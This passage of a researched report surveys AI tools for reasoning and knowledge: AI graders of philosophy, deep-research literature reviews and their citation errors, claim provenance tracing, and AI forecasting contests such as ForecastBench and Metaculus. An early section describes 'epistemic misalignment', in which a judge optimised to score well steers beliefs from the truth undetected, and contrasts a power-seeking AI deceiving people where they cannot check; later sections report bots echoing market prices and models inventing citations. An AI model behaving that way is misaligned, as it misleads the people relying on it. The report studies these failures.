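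Adelstein answers that people can recognise good philosophy well beyond what they can produce. Human philosophers could therefore grade AIs on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, until the AIs surpassed them. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on, in what he calls an escalating ladder. He concedes that a superb Kantian and a superb utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

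The debate experiments suggest that judges also need to see an opposing case. They recognised the better answer more often when they could compare two opponents' arguments, and a more persuasive consultant, arguing unopposed, misled them. If each generation of models simply presented its best work to the generation before it, every step would repeat the consultant's set-up.

Small errors could also grow from one generation of AI graders to the next, which Forethought calls the regress problem. As a rough illustration, suppose the first graders misjudge 5% of arguments and each generation multiplies the error rate by a constant. After ten generations, a constant of 0.8 would reduce the rate to about 0.5%, while a constant of 1.1 would raise it to about 13%. On a subject with no answer key, nobody could see directly whether errors were shrinking or growing.

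Adelstein considers another plan, arguably the most promising, which he credits to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs with different approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. Developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the most accurate one the questions whose answers can't be checked. The AIs would therefore be scored on accuracy instead of graded by opinion. The plan assumes that the same approach is best for both kinds of subject, and Adelstein admits that ethics may instead depend on starting from the right intuitions.

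If these plans fall short, the outcome depends on how they fail. In its April 2026 article, Forethought distinguished two problems that could result from a lack of ground truth, meaning an independent signal of whether an answer was right. The lack might stop anyone from building a strong tool, or developers might find methods good enough to build a powerful tool that is aimed at something slightly different from the truth. Forethought calls the second outcome epistemic misalignment, in which the tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth without its users or makers detecting it.

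A misaligned argument judge could do damage with no aim beyond scoring well, unlike a power-seeking AI, which might deceive people on purpose where they can't check it. Forethought worries most about conceptual research, where it is hard to say what makes a new distinction clarifying rather than merely satisfying. If developers reward whatever researchers find helpful, they may select for distinctions that are only satisfying. As an example of what could go wrong, Forethought describes a civilisation that hands the universe to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or mistreats ones that are.

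Human judgement is the obvious safeguard, but it becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over the rest of the development work. Forethought suggests collecting expert judgements now, because people won't be able to provide them faster in the future. It also calls for research into self-play, in which a model improves by competing with itself, to find forms that there is good reason to expect will lead towards the truth. Debate is one candidate, but its mixed results so far show that this expectation would need substantial support.

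Developers can also create test cases with known flaws by deliberately damaging sound arguments. For example, they could delete the comparison with other routes from a careful report on a bus lane. A machine judge should detect the omission however well the report reads. Developers could use a large set of original and damaged arguments to test whether a judge responds to reasoning or to style, but the test could cover only the kinds of mistake that people already know how to introduce.

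## Literature reviews written by machines

A literature review gathers the studies on a question and weighs them. A council deciding on a bus lane, for example, would learn more from studies of every town that has tried one than from its own journey times. Since late 2024, deep-research agents have been able to produce documents within minutes that look like literature reviews.

A systematic review is meant to find as many potentially relevant studies as possible, according to a definition from the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at York quoted in UBC Wiki's *Systematic reviews*.

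| Document | Search | Selection | Appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | Looks for every relevant study, using a search that others can repeat | Applies criteria fixed in advance and records why studies fail them | Rates each study's risk of bias by a stated method |
| Narrative review | Draws on what an expert has read or looked up | Follows the author's view of what matters | Criticises studies where the author sees a reason to |
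| Deep-research report | Runs web searches until the agent has enough | Keeps what the agent finds useful, usually without listing the rest | Gives citations, but promises no set assessment of each study |

A deep-research report has the length and citations of a systematic review, so readers may assume that the agent searched as thoroughly. If the report describes twelve successful bus lanes and no failed ones, readers can't tell whether none failed or the agent stopped searching before it found any that did.

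### Where a deep-research agent can go wrong

Suppose the council asks an agent whether bus lanes shorten journeys. Each step can fail:

1. The agent plans by splitting the request into smaller questions. If none of them concerns traffic on nearby streets, the report will probably leave that out.
2. It searches, reads the results and tries new keywords. It may miss studies that sit behind a paywall or use another term, such as "bus priority".
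3. It screens the results for relevance. A bus company's press release may look as relevant as a controlled comparison.
4. It extracts the findings, and might mistake a saving at rush hour for an all-day average.
5. It writes the report, and can blend two studies into a claim that neither supports.
6. It adds citations. A true sentence may get a link to the wrong study, or to a page that never existed.

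*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through three open systems that divide the work among several agents. Most of the agents made many mistakes, but those that summarised a single document did not. In the two systems with stronger models, the main fault was wrong citations by the orchestrator, which coordinates the others. The system with smaller models invented material at every stage. Current models seem to read one paper fairly well but have more trouble keeping track of which claim came from which paper.

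### Tests against human reviewers

PaperQA2, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, searches for papers and follows their citations to find more. A language model then summarises the most promising passages in light of the question, scores their relevance, and answers from the best summaries. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people with, or studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science answered some of the same questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on how well they did. PaperQA2 also wrote encyclopaedia articles about human genes, and experts graded statements from these articles and from Wikipedia without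 knowing the source.

Another system, otto-SR, automates parts of a systematic review. Its preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compares it with graduate-level researchers on two laborious stages: screening search results for studies that belong in the review, and extracting data from those studies.

| System and task | Measure | System | People |
|---|---|---|---|
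| PaperQA2, questions about papers | Correct, of the questions it answered | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| PaperQA2, questions about papers | Correct, of all questions | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| PaperQA2, articles about genes | Cited statements that the source supports | 86.1% | 71.2% (Wikipedia) |
| otto-SR, screening | Eligible studies kept (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| otto-SR, screening | Ineligible studies rejected (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
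| otto-SR, data extraction | Data points correct | 93.1% | 79.7% |

PaperQA2 was more precise than the people it was compared with, partly because it declined to answer 21.9% of the questions. Across all the questions, it did about as well as they did. It did worse when its developers made it follow a fixed sequence of steps. They said this was because it could no longer change its search keywords after seeing the results.

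In screening, people missed about 18 of every 100 eligible studies and otto-SR missed about 3. False inclusions matter too, because most search results are irrelevant. Screening 146,276 records at a specificity of 97.9% would leave around 3,000 irrelevant ones for someone to remove.

In its most ambitious test, otto-SR redid and updated the main analyses of 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation whose reviews guide doctors and health policy. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original searches. In the median review, it wrongly excluded none. The new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed significance from a third. Two people checked every discrepancy and the data that went into the new analyses, so the test doesn't show what otto-SR can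 do alone.

Cao, in a conference abstract also called *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (May 2026), reported that the 12 reviews took two days and represented about 12 work-years of traditional effort. He called the performance "superhuman", whereas the word in the preprint's abstract is "high". In *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, Price (2025) relayed a more sceptical reaction from Justin Clark of Bond University, who pointed out to Nature that otto-SR did only two of the big tasks in a review. It did not design the review, run the search, assess risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The developers have since added risk-of-bias assessment. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR's agreement with the reference ratings was 0.98 and 0.95 on two standard checklists and 0.74 on a third.

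OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), answers questions that require drawing on many papers. It drafts an answer from a store of 45 million open-access papers, criticises the draft, searches again for what is missing and checks its citations. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had 16 scientists compare its answers with 108 written by experts, who took about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller model trained for the task. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o alone 32% of the time.

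The scientists' preference is weak evidence of citation quality. On the same set of questions, the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar scored only 37.5 out of 100 on an automatic measure of whether each statement is supported and each citation is needed. Asai and colleagues say that OpenScholar's citation accuracy matches that of human experts, so either the measure is very strict or experts also cite loosely. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes the system's successors, including one that searches in several steps and writes longer reports.

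### Missing sources and unsupported claims

Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o made up 78–90% of its citations when it had to cite recent papers without a search tool. Search has made invented sources much less common, but a real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often ten AI systems invented the links they cited. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The archive is incomplete, so this method counts some real pages as invented. Rates ranged from 3% to 13% across the systems. OpenAI's deep-research agent invented 3.5% of its links, and Google's, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3%. The two agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared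 with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects that product.

Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model used the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

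*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that opens the page cited for each claim in a report and uses a language model to judge whether the page supports the claim. Across the 11 leading commercial models tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

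Models did worse when they were allowed to search more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse their sources when they have too many to combine.

The true rates may be less alarming, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Human citations are imperfect too. In the PaperQA2 study, Wikipedia's sources supported only 71.2% of its cited statements. That study used different graders and subjects, so the comparison does not show that the best models cite better than Wikipedia's editors.

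Even a far more accurate agent would rarely produce a flawless long report. Suppose each citation holds with probability 0.98, independently of the rest. The chance that all 100 citations in a report hold is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. For an even chance of a flawless report, each citation would have to hold 99.3% of the time. Errors probably cluster in practice, which makes flawless reports more common for the same average. If half of all reports had no errors and the other half had 4% bad citations, about 51% would be flawless.

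A report whose citations are 98% accurate has, on average, two bad ones in every 100. A reader who checks ten of the 100 at random has only a 19% chance of finding either, so a spot check offers little reassurance. A bad citation could reverse the council's decision if it supports the main estimate, but does no harm if it supports a background remark.

### Reviews that update themselves

A systematic review can take over a year to produce, and new studies start to make it outdated as soon as it is published. A living review adds new studies as they come out. Few teams have the staff to do this, but the developers of otto-SR say it updated one review in 20 minutes. Clark told Nature that software would probably be able to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years. He expected software that could write a review from scratch to take longer to develop.

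Elicit, whose 2022 workflow summarised eight abstracts at a time, now sells a product for systematic reviews that screens up to 40,000 papers. It records a reason and a supporting quotation for every decision, and can act as the second reviewer alongside a person. Elicit claims 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity when screening abstracts, and 99.5% and 70% for full texts. If both stages perform this well in sequence, the product would keep about 96.5% of eligible studies and reject 97.9% of ineligible ones, almost the same as otto-SR.

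Policymakers often need an answer within days. One review consultant, quoted in Elicit's publicity, said he had completed a quick review of over 100 studies in a day for a policy brief. In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggested that the non-partisan agency he proposed could openly review whether other AI systems producing knowledge for government are truth-seeking, instead of using AI to inform policy itself. An automated evidence service would need such a review because a minister has no time to check 100 citations.

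### Tracing a claim to its source

A claim can be cited accurately and still rest on weak evidence. A newspaper might report that bus lanes cut journey times by 20% and correctly cite a council document, which in turn cites a consultant whose figure comes from a computer simulation. Each source is quoted correctly, although no one in the chain has measured actual journey times.

Forethought's proposal for "provenance tracing" would let a reader tap the newspaper's claim and see the whole chain, with a reliability score for each link. The software would work roughly as follows:

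1. It splits documents into single claims and marks each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion.
2. It follows each borrowed claim's citations back, and estimates the likely source where the author names none.
3. It scores the sources, allowing for conflicts of interest and for groups of papers that cite one another in a circle.
4. It stores the results in a public database, where people can endorse or dispute individual links.

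An AI answer that gave no sources would score poorly, so developers would have a reason to make their systems easier to audit. In 2025, Forethought saw no obvious technical obstacle to building this, but warned that errors could accumulate when models work on other models' output.

The system is also hard to start because it is most useful once it covers a lot. Forethought suggested beginning with one large collection, such as Wikipedia, or with fields where people building AI tools need very reliable facts. Tracing citations is mostly objective, but scoring how far to trust a source requires judgment, and people who dispute the scores may reject the whole system.

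### What review organisations allow

In 2024 Cochrane and three other networks that produce evidence reviews (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) set up a joint group on AI methods. Their 2025 position statement allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't undermine the review's rigour. People must oversee the software, and authors remain responsible for the result and must report any use in which AI made or suggested a judgement. A Cochrane author could therefore use a tool like otto-SR for screening, but could not submit a deep-research report as a finished review.

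Review authors may struggle to show that a language-model tool is good enough. Lai, Sousa-Pinto, Cao and colleagues found, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, that studies of these tools rarely described safeguards that a reader could verify.

### Is this too modest a goal?

Finnveden thought that automating meta-analyses of medical trials was too unambitious, because someone could perfect it without speeding up strategic work much overall. AI policy, for example, has few randomised trials to combine. Elicit's sales also suggest that customers will pay for this work without help from people who care about epistemics.

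One reply is that reviews offer a rare chance to score a machine on a long piece of research. Judges can count the studies it missed and the numbers it copied wrongly, which they can't do for an essay on geopolitical strategy. Finnveden himself wanted AI systems to build a track record on important real questions. The tools for checking citations and tracing claims would also work on a policy report that contains no trials. This is a good argument for the checking tools but a weaker one for faster screening, which will save many hours in medicine but does little for the decisions about advanced AI that worried him.

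### When the studies themselves are wrong

Ought warned Elicit's users in 2022 that the tool was only as good as the research it used, and advised them to search for both sides of a question. A more complete search does not fix flaws in the research and can make them harder to see. Suppose every study of a treatment overstates its benefit by 3 points, perhaps because disappointing results go unpublished, and each also has a random error of about 10 points. A review of four such studies has a margin of error of about 10 points, so its range usually includes the true benefit. With 100 studies the margin shrinks to about 2 points, so the estimate looks more precise, but its range usually excludes the true benefit.

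Machines can also amplify existing flaws. One of OpenScholar's searches keeps the ten most-cited papers for each set of keywords, and its ranking gives weight to citation counts. A highly cited but mistaken paper therefore has an advantage over a less-cited paper that corrects it. If thousands of machine-written reviews then cite the mistaken paper, its advantage grows.

Human reviewers work from the same literature, and machines may be better at finding contradictions in it. PaperQA2 checked the claims in 93 biology papers against other research, which few people would have the patience to do, and found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Human experts confirmed 70% of them. Otto-SR's high agreement on risk of bias is less reassuring, because it shows that the software rates studies much as people do, and neither can assess a trial that nobody published.

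Contradictions between studies reveal an error only when some study got the answer right. If a whole field makes the same mistake, a machine will find that the papers agree and report a consensus. Correcting the mistake then requires new research or access to unpublished results, and a faster review helps only by showing sooner where the evidence is thin.

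## How AI forecasting went from helping people to rivalling them

Forecasts are easier to check than literature reviews because they can eventually be compared with what happened. Researchers can therefore test machines against the best human forecasters on questions about politics, business and war. The results are still disputed because it is hard to design a fair contest.

### Scoring a forecast

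The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower average score over many questions means more accurate forecasts. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

The score rewards people for stating what they believe. If events of some kind really do happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 80% will average

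0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

If every question has an 80% chance of resolving yes, the best Brier score a forecaster can expect is 0.16, from saying 80% each time. Always saying 100% would average 0.20, and always saying 50% would average 0.25. On questions with near-certain answers, a good forecaster could get close to zero. A Brier score therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were, and the safest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same ones.

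The most modest claim about AI forecasting is that people with an AI assistant forecast better than similar people without one. This can be true even if the assistant forecasts worse than the people it helps.

A stronger claim is that AI matches a crowd, usually meaning the average or median forecast of many people. Crowds are hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose one person says 60%, another says 100%, and the event happens. They score 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08, while their average forecast of 80% scores 0.04.

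The strongest of these claims is that AI matches superforecasters. Matching the median of a group of superforecasters is harder than matching a typical one, because the median also benefits from averaging. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing one model with a superforecaster median is unfair to the model. This objection applies less to current bots, many of which average several forecasts of their own.

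### From GPT-3 to forecasting assistants

Autocast, a dataset that Zou and colleagues released in 2022, paired thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments with a dated news archive. Researchers could therefore give a model only news published before the outcome was known. The models did far worse than human forecasters, though their performance improved with size and with access to relevant news.

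Around the same time, people tried to get probabilities directly from GPT-3. One method was to ask a question, such as whether a president would still be in office at the end of the year, and compare how likely the model was to continue with "yes" or "no". Another was to ask for a percentage, which worked poorly on its own but somewhat better when the prompt showed how to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. In one worked example, the chance of a schism in the Catholic Church in 2023 was estimated from about 40 schisms in 2,000 years and four in the last 100. This gave a base rate of 3% a year, which was raised to 5% because of tensions with the German church. In February 2023 the forecasts were still mediocre.

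In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that wrote search queries, selected and summarised news articles, and combined several forecasts from language models. It was nearly as accurate as the human crowd on average, and matched it on some kinds of question. The same year, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of a dozen models and found no detectable difference in accuracy from a human crowd, though they used so few questions that they could have missed a moderate difference.

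Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a trial of AI assistants with 991 people. Participants who could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24–28% more accurate than those of a control group with a weaker model. One version gave advice in the style of a superforecaster, and the other was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, but both helped. The benefit may therefore have come partly from talking a question through. The trial is good evidence that AI helped people forecast, but not that the AI's own forecasts were sound.

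### How past events leak into a test

The main weakness of backtesting, or testing a system on past events, is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the system before it answers. The leak can come from the model itself if its training data runs later than its developers think. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to pretend not to know. Search can also leak the outcome. For example, a system might have to forecast whether a minister will resign by June using only articles from before May. If a newspaper published a profile of the minister in April and later added a line about her successor, the page may still carry its April date, so the system could read it and learn that she left.

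In September 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their forecasting system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The system scored 0.0999 before they applied a statistical correction to its probabilities, which they did not apply to the crowd's. Halawi then tested the system on other questions and found that the result did not hold. Critics also suspected that the search engine had misdated some articles.

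A later system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, which could matter because the lead was only 0.003. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of the questions, and the system would otherwise have scored about 0.11 on them, they would improve its average by 0.0033, enough to account for the entire lead.

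The remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does this. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs it and sets new questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Metaculus has run live tournaments for bots since 2024, and its own professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

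AI forecasting improved rapidly in live testing. The public's median forecast had ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but was 22nd by October 2025. That month, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted Nate Silver's prediction that AI would match top forecasters in 10–15 years with Tyler Cowen's prediction of one or two.

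### How a current bot works

Cassi is a British start-up whose system was the top-ranked AI on Metaculus's leaderboard in late November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described the version it entered in ForecastBench in 2025:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
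2. A search tool retrieves recent material, and the system discards what is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models, in this case o3 and GPT-5, make separate forecasts and explain them.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.
5. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system compares its forecast with the market price. When the two differ widely, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

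For a question about whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March, the smaller questions might concern inflation, recent speeches and how often the bank has acted against expectations. If the models produce a forecast of 60% and the market is at 90%, the last step prompts a model to identify what the traders might know.

That step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Superforecasters led the best AI systems by only 0.017 at the time. Much of Cassi's standing therefore depended on access to a market price.

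An elaborate scaffold isn't essential. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question, web search and a programming tool, averaged eight forecasts, and tied with Cassi. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that model choice mattered most in its early tournaments, when simple bots using the best models finished in the top five. It estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress, but only when built on a strong model.

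Longer reasoning also improves forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 256, or somewhat higher because all the bots answered the same questions. Forecasting is thus a clear case of general model gains carrying over to a task that matters for epistemics.

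### The July 2026 parity claim

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best, and the others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system and an anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which no named AI system had done before.

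In January, Bastani and his co-authors had extrapolated that AI would reach overall parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Superforecasters surveyed for a report published in February had expected AI to beat them on the benchmark by 2028.

FRI tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't show that the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate, since a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. FRI said its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

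The human scores in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The latest systems answered none of the same questions, so FRI adjusts scores for difficulty to compare the two groups, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

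Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Using the median forecast gives the benefit of averaging but not of discussion. The baseline's age could also matter because human forecasters now use AI for research and may be more accurate than in 2024.

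Good Judgment also disputed that market questions test judgement about unusual events. FRI's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with sports or climate data can make a good start on these, and bots handle data well. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster also objected that FRI tests so many systems every two weeks that one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

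Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but FRI concedes the most important of these criticisms, which concerns the old baseline. The criticisms show that ForecastBench can't establish that AI matches a team of superforecasters working as they normally do, but not that the team would win.

### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, forecasters can see a market price for each market question. A bot that repeats this price may look skilled even though the traders did the forecasting. Good Judgment pointed out, citing an earlier FRI post, that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

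Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of more than 423,000 forecasts, worked out what copying would score. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
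| FRI's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeated the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

FRI's test models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the price, and when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. These models had no news and no elaborate scaffold, so their scores are little evidence of how well Cassi can forecast alone. But the scores do show how much of a respectable score can come from the price.

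Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entrants did better or worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi and the superforecaster median were significantly better. Cassi's Brier score beat the market's by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecaster median's beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). These intervals overlap almost completely, so Cassi's higher rank is very weak evidence that it forecasts better than the superforecasters.

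Dominus thinks it is fair to leave these two results uncorrected, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it had done well on this same leaderboard.

Two good forecasters will often agree, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a bot copied it. Superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Copying matters most to someone who wants a forecast on a question that no market covers, because a bot that depends on prices would have none to use.

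Good Judgment also described a Financial Times backtest on American interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market but did not beat it, and according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market-based figures. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. That is a small advantage on one question, since a forecast of 92% scores 0.0064 when the event happens and a forecast of 100% scores 0. It would take many such decisions to show that the superforecasters' extra confidence was justified.

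Large trading profits can be consistent with the finding that no bot reliably beats the market. One of the developers of Preseen, a forecasting start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But traders can bet only when they think the price is wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores entrants on every question. Bots can also search hundreds of markets for pricing mistakes faster than people can, and the public hears more about traders who win than about those who lose.

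### Professionals against bots

Metaculus offers a better comparison in some ways, because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. Its spring 2026 contest had 99 questions that both sides answered. Ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones wouldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined each side's forecasts.

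If an event happens, the bots' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means the bots did worse. The last column of the table illustrates each average with an example in which the professionals gave an 80% chance to something that happened.

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant? | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 80% |
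|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 79.8% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals have come out ahead every time, but in 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that professionals led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but that statement was out of date by September, when Metaculus published the spring results.

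The bots' average score fell in early 2025 while models were improving, so the results don't follow a smooth trend. The early estimates were also imprecise, whereas the spring estimate has a narrower 95% interval, from −4.87 to 2.37. At the lower end, the bots would have given about 76% where the professionals gave 80%. The spring result is stronger evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides, because it limits how far behind the bots could plausibly be and doesn't depend on a baseline from 2024.

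Individual bots lag further behind the professionals than the bot team does. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to the team doesn't necessarily help, as a combination of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

### The first AI win in a Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest in which people and bots compete individually. A standard bot run by Metaculus finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025. In spring 2026, people took first and second place and Preseen's bot came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

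A bot won a seasonal Cup on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that this was the first AI victory in such a Cup and that other AIs came second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. The winner, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

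The 15% forecast scored 0.72, which is poor, but one surprise doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. One Cup also doesn't show that bots are better than people, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and luck affects the rankings heavily. When Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings partway through, only two of the ten best human forecasters from spring were in the top ten, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen from the top ten in spring to 40th. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

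Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, called such placings "exhibition results" in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026). A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August he thought they were close, because a bot could do a week of his research in half an hour. One bot had read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files to answer a single Cup question.

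### Questions the contests leave out

Almost all this evidence concerns events whose outcomes are known within months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this.

Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Cassi replied that it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions.

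Forecasts about AI itself have also gone badly. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this as one of several times forecasters underestimated AI. Some experts think these underestimates are really one large correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect that starting from base rates, which works well on most subjects, fails when change is accelerating.

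## What cheap automated forecasts are proposed for

When a forecast costs a few dollars, people can afford one for decisions that wouldn't justify hiring a superforecaster. In 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* described many decisions as "a pair of conditional forecasting questions in disguise". For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising this month needs to know its likely revenue with and without the spending.

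Suppose a bot forecasts revenue of $62 million with the advertising and $44 million without it. The gap is $18 million, so the campaign looks worth its cost. But both forecasts can be accurate and the advice still wrong. Say that half of the company's months are strong, with $60 million in revenue before any advertising, and half are weak, with $40 million. Advertising adds $6 million to either. Managers prefer to advertise when demand is high, so 80% of the months with advertising are strong, compared with 20% of the months without it. Average revenue, in millions, is then

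with advertising: 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 46 = 62

without advertising: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44

Two-thirds of the gap reflects when managers choose to advertise. The campaign itself brings in $6 million and costs $10 million.

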